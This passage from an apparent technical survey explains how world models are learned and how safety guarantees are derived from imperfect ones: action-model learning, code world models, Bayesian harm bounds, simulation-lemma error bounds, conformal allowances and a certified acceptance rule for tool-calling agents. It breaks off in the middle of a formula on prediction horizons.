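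### When an action works and what it changes

An action model lists each action's preconditions (the facts that must hold for it to work) and effects (the facts it changes). Planning programs need these models, but they are hard to write correctly by hand. Action-model learning infers them from recorded steps.

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, study the case where an agent may never fail an action, not even to learn from it. Their example is a team of tiny robots that deliver drugs inside a patient's body. The data are therefore recordings of successful runs only, perhaps with a person at the controls. A program cuts each recording into triplets $\langle s, a, s' \rangle$, where $s$ is the set of facts that hold before action $a$ and $s'$ the set that hold after it. The triplets $\mathcal{T}(a)$ for one action put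 limits on its preconditions and effects:

$$\emptyset \subseteq \text{pre}(a) \subseteq \bigcap_{\mathcal{T}(a)} s, \qquad \bigcup_{\mathcal{T}(a)} (s' \setminus s) \subseteq \text{eff}(a) \subseteq \bigcap_{\mathcal{T}(a)} s'$$

If a fact was false before even one successful execution of an action, it cannot be a precondition. A fact that was true before every successful execution may be a precondition or a coincidence. Any fact that became true during the action must be an effect, and every effect must hold after every execution.

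Suppose that every recording of "lift the cup" begins with the gripper closed, the cup upright and the kitchen lamp on. Stern and Juba's method treats all three facts as preconditions, and counts only the changes in the recordings as effects. They prove that the resulting model is safe, meaning that whenever it permits an action, the action works and has exactly the predicted result. This is mainly because the learned preconditions include everything the action really needs. But the model also rules out lifting a cup with the lamp off until someone adds a successful recording of it.

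They also calculate how many recordings are enough. With $|A|$ actions and $|X|$ state variables of at most $d$ values each, the planner will solve all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of new problems, with probability $1-\delta$, after

$$m \ge \frac{(2 \ln d)\,|A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

recordings. One of their examples has a truck, a package and three locations, which makes two variables, up to four values and twelve useful actions. For $\epsilon = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives about 3,600 recordings. That is a lot for one truck, but the number grows only in proportion to the number of variables, while the number of possible states grows exponentially. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the method to actions with parameters, such as "lift $x$", so that a recording of one cup also counts for another. The formula assumes that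 new problems come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. If they don't, the planner may fail to find plans more often, but the plans it does find remain safe.

Failed actions provide information that successes cannot. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, keep track of every action model that fits both the successes and the failures. After the successful lifts above, there are eight possible sets of preconditions, one for each subset of the three facts. A successful lift in the dark rules out the four that include the lamp. A failed lift with the gripper open and the cup upright then rules out the two that leave out the gripper. Two candidates remain, one requiring only a closed gripper and the other also requiring an upright cup. They can't be told apart using recordings in which the cup is upright.

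Their algorithm stores only the two models at the ends of this range. The pessimistic model has the most requirements, so its plans always work, but it rules out many others that would also work. The optimistic model has the fewest, so its plans may fail, but if it allows no plan for a problem, none exists. Aineto and Scala prove that both models converge to the true one given enough examples.

These guarantees assume that each action has a fixed result, that the agent observes every fact, and that the list of facts includes everything relevant. The last assumption is especially hard to meet in a kitchen. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, illustrated the difficulty with crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other, and people can always think of further requirements. If the list of facts omits "handle cracked",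 a learning algorithm cannot learn a precondition about it from any number of recordings.

### World models written as programs

A computer program can describe a ball bouncing off a bat or water moving in a cup, which a list of true and false facts is too crude to do, and large language models can write programs. In the basic method, a language model reads some recorded transitions and writes a function that takes a situation and an action and returns the next situation. A test program runs the function on the recorded transitions and compares its output with what happened. The language model then uses the mismatches to revise the code.

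Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an early system of this kind, which writes Python code for both transitions and rewards. The program must match the recorded interactions and also be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find a route to reward in it. An agent that has never reached its goal can then follow the predicted route, which leads either to the reward or to a new mismatch between the program and the environment. In grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model throughout. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the approach saves computation because the language model builds a simulator instead of acting as one, so the finished program runs without further calls to it. *Generating Code World Models with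 Large Language Models* (2024) used tree search to guide the writing and repair of such programs.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that finding one large program that explains everything is intractable even for Atari video games. Their system instead combines many small programs, which they call experts. One expert might state that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives a horizontal velocity of −2. For each feature $f$ of an object, such as its horizontal velocity, an expert gives a high probability to the value its program outputs and a low probability to the rest. If the program outputs nothing for that feature, all values are equally probable. The model raises each expert's probability to the power of a weight $\theta_i$ and multiplies the results:

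$$p_\theta(o^f_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z_f} \prod_i p_i(o^f_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

The constant $Z_f$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the velocity can only be −2 or 0. The "left" expert has a weight of 1 and gives −2 a probability of 90%. Another expert, for players touching a wall, has a weight of 2 and gives 0 a probability of 90%. The product for −2 is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$ and the product for 0 is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$, so the combined model gives a 90% probability that the player stays still.

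A language model first writes experts from small batches of recorded transitions. An optimiser then finds the weights that make the whole record most probable, and the system deletes every expert whose weight is below a threshold. The system repeats these steps when new recordings arrive. An expert that often contradicts the record gets a low weight and is deleted, so nobody has to find the faulty line in a program of more than 4,000 lines. The system also learns hard constraints, which exclude physically impossible scenes.

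Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, giving it a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each game. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstration never earned a reward. They also made a variant of each game with the same kinds of object as the original. The Pong variant has three balls and three opponents, and the Montezuma's Revenge variant has a new map with more skulls and ladders. The system received no demonstrations of the variants. PPO, in the table below, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses no world model.

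| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World's negative score means that it lost heavily, though by less than the other methods with little data. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means that the agent collected a key. The planner succeeded in five of nine tries on the original level and four of nine on the variant, so it was less reliable than the scores of 100 suggest.

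On 1,000 random frames, PoE-World predicted the complete next observation correctly 31% of the time in Montezuma's Revenge and 43% in the variant. For single attributes of moving objects, it was right 76% and 83% of the time, compared with 58% and 65% for WorldCoder, whose program let the player fly around the map. Removing the hard constraints cut the planner's successes to two in nine on each level but barely changed how accurately the model predicted the next observation. Nine tries per level is a small sample, but the difference suggests that average single-step accuracy poorly predicts whether a model can support a long plan.

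PoE-World learns from lists of objects, not from pixels. A detector produces these lists, and the researchers tested only two games because they had to repair the detector by hand for each one. An engineer who wanted such a model for the cup would first need a reliable detector for water.

In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai (2026) describes a system that first makes short test movements to choose a qualitative form for the dynamics, then fits the free parameters to recorded traces by minimising prediction error over several steps. For the cup, the first stage might determine whether the contents slosh or move with the cup like a solid, and the second would estimate how fast they slosh. The system's mean planning success was 69.0%, 23.5 percentage points above the best earlier code-based method, and the improvement was largest where choosing the right form was essential.

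A capable language model might do as well by keeping notes in plain English as by testing code against recorded data. Some evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against observed transitions, simplifies it and uses it to plan. The agent solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4, but these scores don't show which steps mattered.

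Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four agents to separate the steps. The first kept a written description of the game. The second also had to maintain a program. The third was also regularly prompted to simplify its program by replacing special cases with shared rules. The fourth also had to reproduce all recorded observations exactly, and was given templates and checking tools to do so. The fourth agent ranked first with both language models at both levels of reasoning effort, though sometimes narrowly, and it used substantially more resources. Requiring a program without the exact test did not reliably help, since with GPT-5.5 the agent that kept only a written description did better at both levels.

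Each agent played each game only once per setting, so the narrow differences may be due to chance. In a follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the agent with the written description completed every level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The agent with the exact test still scored higher and succeeded at lower effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games, and Rodionov makes no claims about games outside the public set.

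### Correcting a language model with a few rules

Text about everyday life already contains much of what a world model needs, so a language model may need only a few corrections to model a particular environment. *WALL-E* (2024) introduced a method for learning these corrections, and *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended it.

The agent acts in the environment while the language model predicts whether each action will succeed. A program compares the predictions with the outcomes and collects the predictions that were wrong. The language model also reads the real transitions and proposes rules, for example that making an item fails if there is no table nearby. WALL-E 2.0 adds a graph of which materials each item requires and another of where the agent has seen things. The language model then translates the rules and graphs into short Python functions. When a function applies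 to a situation, its result overrides the language model's prediction. If the result is "failure", the function also returns a suggestion, and the agent revises its plan before acting.

The number of functions grows with experience, so the system keeps only those that correct the most mistakes. If $D_r$ is the set of wrong predictions that rule $r$ corrects, and $l$ is the largest number of rules allowed, the aim is

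$$\mathcal{R}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{R},\ |\mathcal{R}| \le l}\ \Big|\bigcup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D_r\Big|$$

A greedy algorithm first picks the rule that corrects the most errors, then the rule that corrects the most of the remaining errors, and so on. Suppose there are six errors. Rule A corrects errors 1 to 4, rule B corrects 3 to 5, and rule C corrects 5 and 6. The algorithm picks A, then C, and discards B. Greedy selection may not find the smallest set of rules that corrects all the errors, but for any given number of rules, it corrects at least 63% as many errors as the best choice would.

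The formula counts only the errors that a rule corrects. A rule under which an action always fails would correct every case where the language model wrongly predicted that the action would succeed, and the formula would not penalise the rule for overriding correct predictions. For a safety check, it would make sense to count both the corrected errors and the overridden correct predictions.

Zhou and colleagues tested WALL-E 2.0 in Mars, a game similar to Minecraft that changes the terrain, the rules of survival or the order of tasks so that common sense misleads the player. In some versions, for example, cows shoot arrows. WALL-E 2.0 earned an average reward of 6.7 over eight versions, compared with 5.1 for the original WALL-E and 5.5 for IfR, an earlier method that states its rules in natural language. On a score that gives more weight to rare achievements, WALL-E 2.0 reached 15.3%, compared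 with 8.3% for WALL-E and 7.4% for IfR. DreamerV3, a neural world model, earned a higher average reward of 7.9, but it trained for a million steps, while WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600.

When only the rules of survival changed, WALL-E 2.0 earned 13.8 and IfR 7.7, but when the terrain changed as well, WALL-E 2.0 earned 5.5 and IfR 6.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rules suit specific mechanics and cannot fully capture more general ones. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, WALL-E 2.0 had a 98% success rate on 134 test tasks, up from 95% for the original WALL-E.

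### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Recordings of people at work may also reveal unwritten constraints. If people carry a cup across a desk ten times and never pass it over the laptop, an engineer might infer the constraint "keep liquids away from the laptop".

The strength of this evidence for the constraint depends on what other routes people could have taken. Suppose there are four equally convenient routes, one of which passes over the laptop. People who don't care about the laptop would avoid that route in all ten independent carries with probability $(3/4)^{10}$, or about 5.6%. People who obey the constraint would always avoid it, so the recordings are about 18 times as likely if people obey the constraint as if they don't care. But if the route over the laptop were twice as long as the others, people would avoid it anyway, and the same recordings would be almost no evidence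 for the constraint. Inferring the constraint therefore requires a model of what the people were trying to achieve.

Even with such a model, the recordings fit many constraints. If the route over the laptop is also the only one near the edge of the desk, the recordings favour "stay away from the edge" by the same 18 to 1. Both constraints fit all ten carries, but they rule out different routes once somebody moves the laptop. A constraint that forbids everything except the recorded routes fits at least as well, but it would stop the arm from ever trying a new one. Preconditions present a similar problem, since a fact that was present every time may be a coincidence. The problem can be harder to resolve for constraints because demonstrations of good behaviour usually contain no violations. Asking people for their reasons may settle some cases.

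### Keeping every plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a safety check for cases where several theories fit the data. It keeps all the plausible theories and rejects an action if any of them predicts too much risk. They intend this as a possible verifier for guaranteed safe AI.

A theory $\tau$ gives a probability to every observation, and to harm ($H = 1$) for any action $x$ under consideration. Each theory starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$, and recorded data $D$ change it by Bayes' rule:

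$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\, P_\tau(D)$$

Suppose that three theories of spilling remain. The first has a posterior probability of 0.90 and predicts a 1% chance that the next movement spills water. The second has 0.09 and predicts 5%, and the third has 0.01 and predicts 90%. The weighted average is

$$0.90 \times 1\% + 0.09 \times 5\% + 0.01 \times 90\% = 2.25\%$$

If the third theory is true, this average understates the risk by a factor of 40. The worst-case prediction is 5% among the first two theories and 90% among all three, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the third theory still counts as plausible.

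Bengio and colleagues decide this with a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They list the theories from most to least probable, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that theory and all those above it. The second theory stays if $\alpha$ is at most $0.09/0.99$, or about 0.091, and the third stays if $\alpha$ is at most 0.01. Let $I^\alpha$ be the set of theories that stay and $\tau^*$ the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for all actions,

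$$P(H=1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

If each of the three theories had a prior of 1/3, a guarantee that may fail 5% of the time would need $\alpha$ below 0.0167. The engineer could choose 0.015, which drops the third theory and gives a limit of 5%. A guarantee that may fail 1% of the time would need $\alpha$ below 0.0033, which keeps the third theory and raises the limit to 90%.

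The proof uses a supermartingale, as the certificates in the previous section do. If the data come from the true theory $\tau^*$, the inverse of its posterior, $1/P(\tau^* \mid D)$, is a supermartingale, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$. Because $\delta P(\tau^*)$ is more than $\alpha$, the true theory stays in the set, and the largest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's.

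The paper also has a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. This result uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm. In the example, the products are 0.009, 0.0045 and 0.009, so the first and third theories tie. If the third theory's posterior were slightly lower, the first would have the highest product, and the limit would drop from 90% to 1%. The result holds only once there is enough data, and the theorem does not specify how much.

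The main guarantee requires the list of theories to include the true one, with a prior above zero. Harm must also be defined, though the theories can include ambiguities in the definition. The observations don't have to be independent, and the state doesn't have to be fully visible. A list that includes the true theory is possible for a game with known mechanics, but for a kitchen it would need a theory that correctly describes the water, the arm and the people nearby.

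Bengio and colleagues tested their limits on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features. A hidden vector determines which features increase the average reward, and each of its 1,024 possible values is a theory. The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's preference for arms with high expected rewards conflicts with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each guardrail.

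With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept both deaths and rewards low. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. This is a problem for the method because its guarantee requires a very small $\alpha$. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when the risk limit was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk would kill the agent with a probability of about 93%.

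Bengio and colleagues list several open problems besides excessive caution. Computing the posterior and finding the most pessimistic plausible theory are both hard, and a complete theory of a real environment may be too large to use. Someone also has to translate an ordinary-language definition of harm into a quantity that can be assigned probabilities. If a neural network estimates the limit, its errors could invalidate the guarantee, especially if the agent learns to exploit them.

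### Conditions that nobody recorded

Bayes' rule also makes clear what more data cannot do. For independent observations, the ratio between two theories after data $D$ is

$$\frac{P(\tau_1 \mid D)}{P(\tau_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(\tau_1)}{P(\tau_2)} \prod_{z \in D} \frac{P_{\tau_1}(z)}{P_{\tau_2}(z)}$$

If the theories make the same predictions for slow movements and different ones for fast movements, and the recordings contain only slow movements, every factor in the product is 1. The ratio would therefore stay at its starting value even after a million more slow carries.

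Exact tests of programs have the same limitation. Rodionov notes that a match with the record does not show that a model will be accurate in unobserved situations. A program with one line for each recorded transition would pass such a test and predict nothing else. Preferring simpler programs rules this one out but can favour a wrong law. The water's surface in a steadily accelerating cup settles at an angle of $\arctan(a/g)$ to the horizontal, where $a$ is the acceleration and $g$ is gravity. At 0.3 metres per second squared this angle is less than 2 degrees, so the rule that a cup spills when it tilts by more than 15 degrees fits recordings of gentle movements well and is simpler than a rule that includes acceleration. At 3 metres per second squared the angle is 17 degrees, so a cup that spills at a 15-degree tilt would spill even when level.

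PoE-World's results on the game variants show that learned rules can carry over to new arrangements. But the variants used kinds of object that had appeared in the demonstrations, so PoE-World already had experts for them. It would have had none for a new kind of enemy.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a case where the condition missing from the data is a faulty sensor. One theory predicts when water spills, and another predicts when the sensor records a spill. While the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If the sensor fails, the data fit the theory about the sensor better, even though it is wrong about the water. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting interference with the sensor as a form of harm. Until the first failure, a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories in the set, so the guardrail can reject an action that would cause that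 failure.

Another response is to collect data where the theories make different predictions. VisualPatchWorld makes short test movements for this purpose. *Schema* (2026) describes a related system, Alice, which searches for revisions of a program that explain new transitions but fail on earlier ones. Alice uses these conflicts to guide exploration because they indicate a distinction the program is missing. For the cup, the engineer could try one fast turn over a sink. In Stern and Juba's setting, where no action may fail, the agent cannot run that experiment and has to treat the fast turn as forbidden.

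## What can be proved about decisions made from an imperfect model

Collecting more data can improve a world model, but the model will still contain errors. Proofs about decisions therefore start from a limit on the model's error and work out how much an error of that size could change the results of those decisions. This calculation is often short, but establishing the limit is much harder, especially for a policy that behaves differently from the one that produced the training data.

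### How a one-step error spreads

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose the real chance that a certain turn spills water is 2% and the model's is 1%. The distance is then 0.01. A single random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 can decide both outcomes. If it is below 0.01, both the real cup and the model's cup spill. If it is between 0.01 and 0.02, only the real cup spills, and otherwise neither does, so the outcomes differ with probability 0.01. Such a pairing is called a coupling, and any two distributions have one in which the outcomes differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance.

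Now let the real arm and the model start in the same state and follow the same policy. If every predicted transition is within distance $e$ of the truth, two runs that have agreed so far separate at the next step with probability at most $e$. They still agree after $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. A spill can occur in one run and not in the other only if they have separated, so for any event

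$$\big|P(\text{event}) - \hat P(\text{event})\big| \le 1-(1-e)^H$$

where $P$ is the real probability and $\hat P$ the model's.

In the earlier example, 6 spills in 200 rollouts gave an upper limit of 11.7% on the chance of a spill in the model. Suppose a longer carry of 100 steps produces the same count. With $e = 0.001$, the bound is $1-0.999^{100}$, or 9.5 percentage points, which raises the limit for the real arm to about 21%. With $e = 0.01$, the bound is 63 points and the limit is 75%, which is useless. The bound adds less than one point only if every prediction is within about 0.0001 of the truth.

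No tighter bound is possible when only $e$ is known. If the real cup spills with probability $e$ at every step and the model never predicts a spill, the difference is exactly $1-(1-e)^H$. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a preprint still under review, uses a chain of the same form to show how the error in a predicted return can grow.

Returns are more sensitive to the horizon than single events, because an early mistake can spoil every later reward. If each step earns at most $R$ and the model's rewards are correct, the predicted return is wrong by at most

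$$\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R\,e$$

For 100 steps worth up to one point each, that is 5 points with $e = 0.001$ and 49.5 with $e = 0.01$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces this quadratic growth to the simulation lemma, a result from 2002. The formula overestimates the error when $e$ is large, because it counts further mistakes in runs that have already gone wrong. In the chain example with $e = 0.01$, the actual error is 36.6 points. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a bound that accounts for this. It grows more slowly than $e$ and can't be tightened further.

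Zhu and colleagues also calculate how much data would establish $e$ for a system with a finite number of states. Let $D$ be the number of states and $m$ the number of combinations of a state and an action. If the engineer uses the observed frequencies as the model, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ every prediction is within $e$ of the truth after

$$n = \frac{D\ln 2 + \ln(4m/\alpha)}{2e^2}$$

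samples of each combination. The shield described earlier divided the cup's situation into 1,000 states. With ten actions, $e = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the formula gives about 350 million samples per combination, or 3.5 trillion in total. One arm taking ten steps a second would need about 11,000 years. For $e = 0.01$ it would need about 110 years, and someone would have to be able to put the arm and the water into any chosen state. A model with more structure would need less data, but then the engineer has to justify the structure.

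### Why an average error does not cover a new policy

Developers usually know a model's average error on recorded data, which is far easier to measure than its worst error. For the policy that produced the recordings, the average can be enough. The coupling argument still works if $e$ varies from step to step, and the chance that the two runs separate is at most the sum of the average errors at each step along the policy's real runs. With an average error of 0.001, that chance is at most 10% over 100 steps. Developers have to measure the average on held-out runs, because a model can fit its training data better than it predicts new data. They also have to measure the error in probabilities, because a small average difference in pixels does not imply a small error in probabilities.

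But an average of 0.001 could mean that the model is completely wrong on one transition in every thousand and exact on the rest. If the wrong predictions all concern fast turns with a full cup, the model could predict no spills for a new policy that makes one such turn on every carry and spills each time.

Either of two further assumptions allows the average error to be extended to a new policy. One is a limit on how much more often the new policy makes any kind of transition. If it makes none of them more than five times as often as the old policy did at the same step, the average error is at most five times as large, so the total over 100 steps could rise from 10 points to 50. If the new policy does something that the old one never did, there is no such limit. The other assumption is that the two policies make similar choices in every state. Small differences still accumulate, and two policies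 that differ in 1% of their choices may have only a 37% chance of still being on the same path after 100 steps. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second version of the simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on the old policy's data and another for the difference between the policies.

A planner searches for actions that the old policy did not take, so it tends to weaken both assumptions. As the planner improves on the recorded behaviour, the error measured on the recorded data becomes less informative about the planner.

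### When an error changes the choice

The bounds above treat all errors alike, but a wrong prediction about the kitchen lamp matters less than one about the water. Zhu and colleagues give an exact formula that separates them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ really earns on average and $\hat J(\pi)$ the return that the model predicts. Then

$$J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t^\pi}\Big[\,r-\hat r+\sum_{s'}\big(P(s')-\hat P(s')\big)\,\hat V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

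Here $r$ and $\hat r$ are the real and predicted rewards, $P(s')$ and $\hat P(s')$ are the real and predicted probabilities of the next state $s'$, and $\hat V_{t+1}(s')$ is the model's predicted return from $s'$ onward. The average $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_t^\pi}$ is over the situations that the policy reaches in the real environment at step $t$.

Suppose a successful carry has a return of 1, and that before a certain turn the model predicts an expected return of 0.9 if the water stays in and 0 if it spills. The real chance of a spill on the turn is 3%, but the model predicts 1%. The error in this prediction changes the expected return by $-0.02 \times 0.9 = -0.018$. If the policy makes the turn on half of its carries, the turn contributes $-0.009$ to the gap. A wrong prediction about the lamp contributes nothing, because the model's expected return is the same whether the lamp is on or off.

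Zhu and colleagues give an example like the lamp, in which the model is always wrong about one irrelevant detail of the next state. The total variation distance is 1, the maximum, yet the model predicts the correct return for every policy. The engineer could make the earlier bound useful by leaving the lamp out of the state, but only after establishing that the lamp is irrelevant.

Very small errors can also reverse a choice. Suppose that one way of holding the cup succeeds 50% of the time and another 49.9%, and that the model puts the second at 50.1%. A planner will pick the worse grip, but its chance of success falls by only 0.1 percentage points. A planner that picks the highest predicted return can never lose more than the combined error in the predicted returns of its choice and of the best alternative. This limit does not hold for decision rules with an abrupt threshold. Zhu and colleagues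 describe a rule that gives up a valuable action whenever the model predicts any reward at all for a certain other action, so a planner can lose the entire reward because of an arbitrarily small error.

Bounds on a model's error can prove that one policy is better than another without proving that the whole model is accurate. The real advantage of a candidate policy over a reference policy is at least the predicted advantage minus the sum of the error bounds for the two policies. If a new route has a predicted success rate of 90%, the current one has 84%, and each prediction is within 2 percentage points of the true rate, the new route is better by at least 2 points. If each prediction is only within 4 points, the comparison is unresolved, and more data about those two routes would be more useful than a generally better model.

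### Whether the model or the planner was at fault

After a failure, an engineer has to decide whether to improve the model or the rule that uses it to make decisions. Zhu and colleagues prove that recordings of the system's own behaviour are not always enough to determine which to improve, however many recordings there are.

In the paper's example, adapted to the cup, the arm can use three grips. Grip A always fails and grip C always works. The planner considers only A and B, and picks A if they look equally good. The model predicts that every grip fails, so the arm always uses A and drops the cup.

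If B would have worked every time, the planner would have chosen it with a correct model, so the whole loss comes from the model's error. If B would also have failed every time, even a perfect model would not have helped, and the whole loss comes from the planner never considering C. Any division between these extremes is possible, depending on how often B works. The recordings show only grip A, so they are identical in every case, and the model's predictions about A are correct. If the loss is $c$, any method that estimates the planner's share from such recordings must be wrong by at least $c/2$ on average in some of these cases, so no method has a smaller worst-case error than always guessing $c/2$.

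The result does not apply if the engineer can experiment. A series of trials with grip B would answer the question. In simulated worlds built on this pattern, such trials raised diagnostic accuracy from 50.25%, about the same as guessing, to 100%.

### Guarantees from a finite summary

One way to avoid measuring every detail is to prove the rule for a much simpler model and then measure how much that model differs from reality. Delgrange (2026) argues in a research agenda, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, that agents should learn such models, which a program can analyse, while they learn to act.

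For the cup, an encoder could sort situations into a finite number of cells, and the model could predict one next cell for each cell and action. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities from a table of these predictions, might find that the policy spills from 2% of starting situations. The engineer then runs the policy on the real arm and counts how often the predicted cell is wrong. If this happens on one step in 2,000, then over 100 steps the errors can add at most $100 \times 0.0005 = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points, to the chance of a spill. The real chance is therefore at most 7%, plus an allowance for the limited number of trials.

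This argument requires that the policy's choice depends only on the cell and that every real spill falls in a cell marked "spilt". If a cell contains both full and half-full cups, the model will often predict the wrong next cell, so the measurement at least reflects the lost information. Using smaller cells can reduce the mismatches but makes the table larger and harder to check.

The 5 points are also valid only for the policy the engineer measured them on. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor. It finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never encountered also use the shortcut. Existing estimates of the error tend to be conservative. They also tend to assume either a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states, so they stop being valid when the policy changes.

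Delgrange proposes updating the estimates while the agent learns and marking routes like the shortcut as uncertified. One basis for this is safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is better under every model that plausibly fits the data. The Bayesian harm bound similarly uses the worst plausible theory. Safe policy improvement methods need a lot of data and work best in small, finite settings. Delgrange notes that a theory for deep networks now exists but does not yet offer practical algorithms for acting with the world model. The proposal is therefore mostly a plan for future work.

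### Conformal prediction and its assumption

Conformal prediction, used earlier to set the allowance for errors in a predicted safety margin, needs neither a finite state space nor a correct model. Suppose the engineer has the prediction errors from 99 held-out carries and is about to make one more carry. If the 100 carries are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted by size. It therefore has a 5% chance of being among the five largest. If the engineer sets the allowance to the 95th smallest of the 99 known errors, the new error will exceed it with a probability of at most 5%.

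In general, with $n$ held-out cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the allowance is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The method gives a large allowance when the model is poor. For a 5% failure rate, it gives no finite allowance with fewer than 19 carries, because $k$ is then larger than $n$.

The proof assumes nothing about water or robots, but it requires exchangeability, which even a partial shift can break. Suppose that 10% of the new carries involve an unfamiliar liquid, a change that can't be detected from the original 99 errors. If the allowance fails on all of those carries and on 5% of the others, it fails on 14.5% overall.

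The guarantee is also an average over all proposals, including those the planner rejects. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a rule accepts only a fraction $p$ of proposals, the failure rate among accepted proposals can be as high as $\alpha/p$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and one proposal in ten accepted, half of the accepted proposals could fail. This is a serious limitation for planners, which pick proposals because they look unusually good.

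### A trial with software tools

Zhu and colleagues tested a rule that puts these allowances together. It accepts a proposed change only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0$$

where $S$ is the advantage that the model predicts, $B$ is a conformal allowance for the model's error, and $\xi$ allows for the limited number of times the model was run. In small simulated worlds with 16 states, accepting every predicted improvement was harmful in 5.10% of 11,520 cases, and their rule reduced this to 0.30%. With little data, the stricter version of the certificate sometimes accepted nothing.

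Their larger experiment used language models that call software tools. For each request, an agent wrote a function call. A second language model, Qwen-AgentWorld, acted as the world model by proposing a revised call and predicting its consequences. Each rule then chose between the original and the revision. The researchers used 20% of the requests to calibrate $B$ and the rest for testing. The table shows the percentage of tasks each of two agents completed, averaged over three benchmarks.

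| Rule for accepting the revision | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 63.5 | 74.0 |
| Always | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| If the world model is confident | 68.7 | 72.5 |
| If a pessimistic estimate of the risk is low | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| If repeated predictions agree | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| If the predicted advantage is positive ($S > 0$) | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Dual-Frontier ($S - B - \xi > 0$) | 91.6 | 92.0 |

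Accepting every revision lowered success rates the most on BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, where Llama's fell from 69% to 22.5%. Dual-Frontier accepted about 58% of the revisions and had the highest success rate for both agents on every benchmark.

Much of the improvement came from the predicted advantage alone. For Llama, accepting revisions with a positive $S$ gained 21 points over the original calls, and the two allowances added another 7. The comparison somewhat favours Dual-Frontier because it had the labelled calibration requests, while the rules based on confidence, pessimism and agreement used fixed thresholds. The calibration and test requests came from the same benchmarks, which makes exchangeability plausible but leaves the effect of a distribution shift untested. Choosing between two function calls also does not test how errors build up over a long rollout.

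### How far ahead a prediction holds

For a long rollout, an engineer may want to know how many steps the model can predict before its error exceeds some tolerance. This depends on the one-step error and on whether the dynamics enlarge small differences or shrink them. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures the rate, with small differences multiplying by $\exp(\lambda)$ at each step. In two papers from June 2026, a mathematician at Stony Brook University uses it to estimate a model's horizon. Wang (2026), in *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models*, calculates the error after $H$ steps as

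$$\text{Err}(H) = d\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\exp(\lambda t)$$

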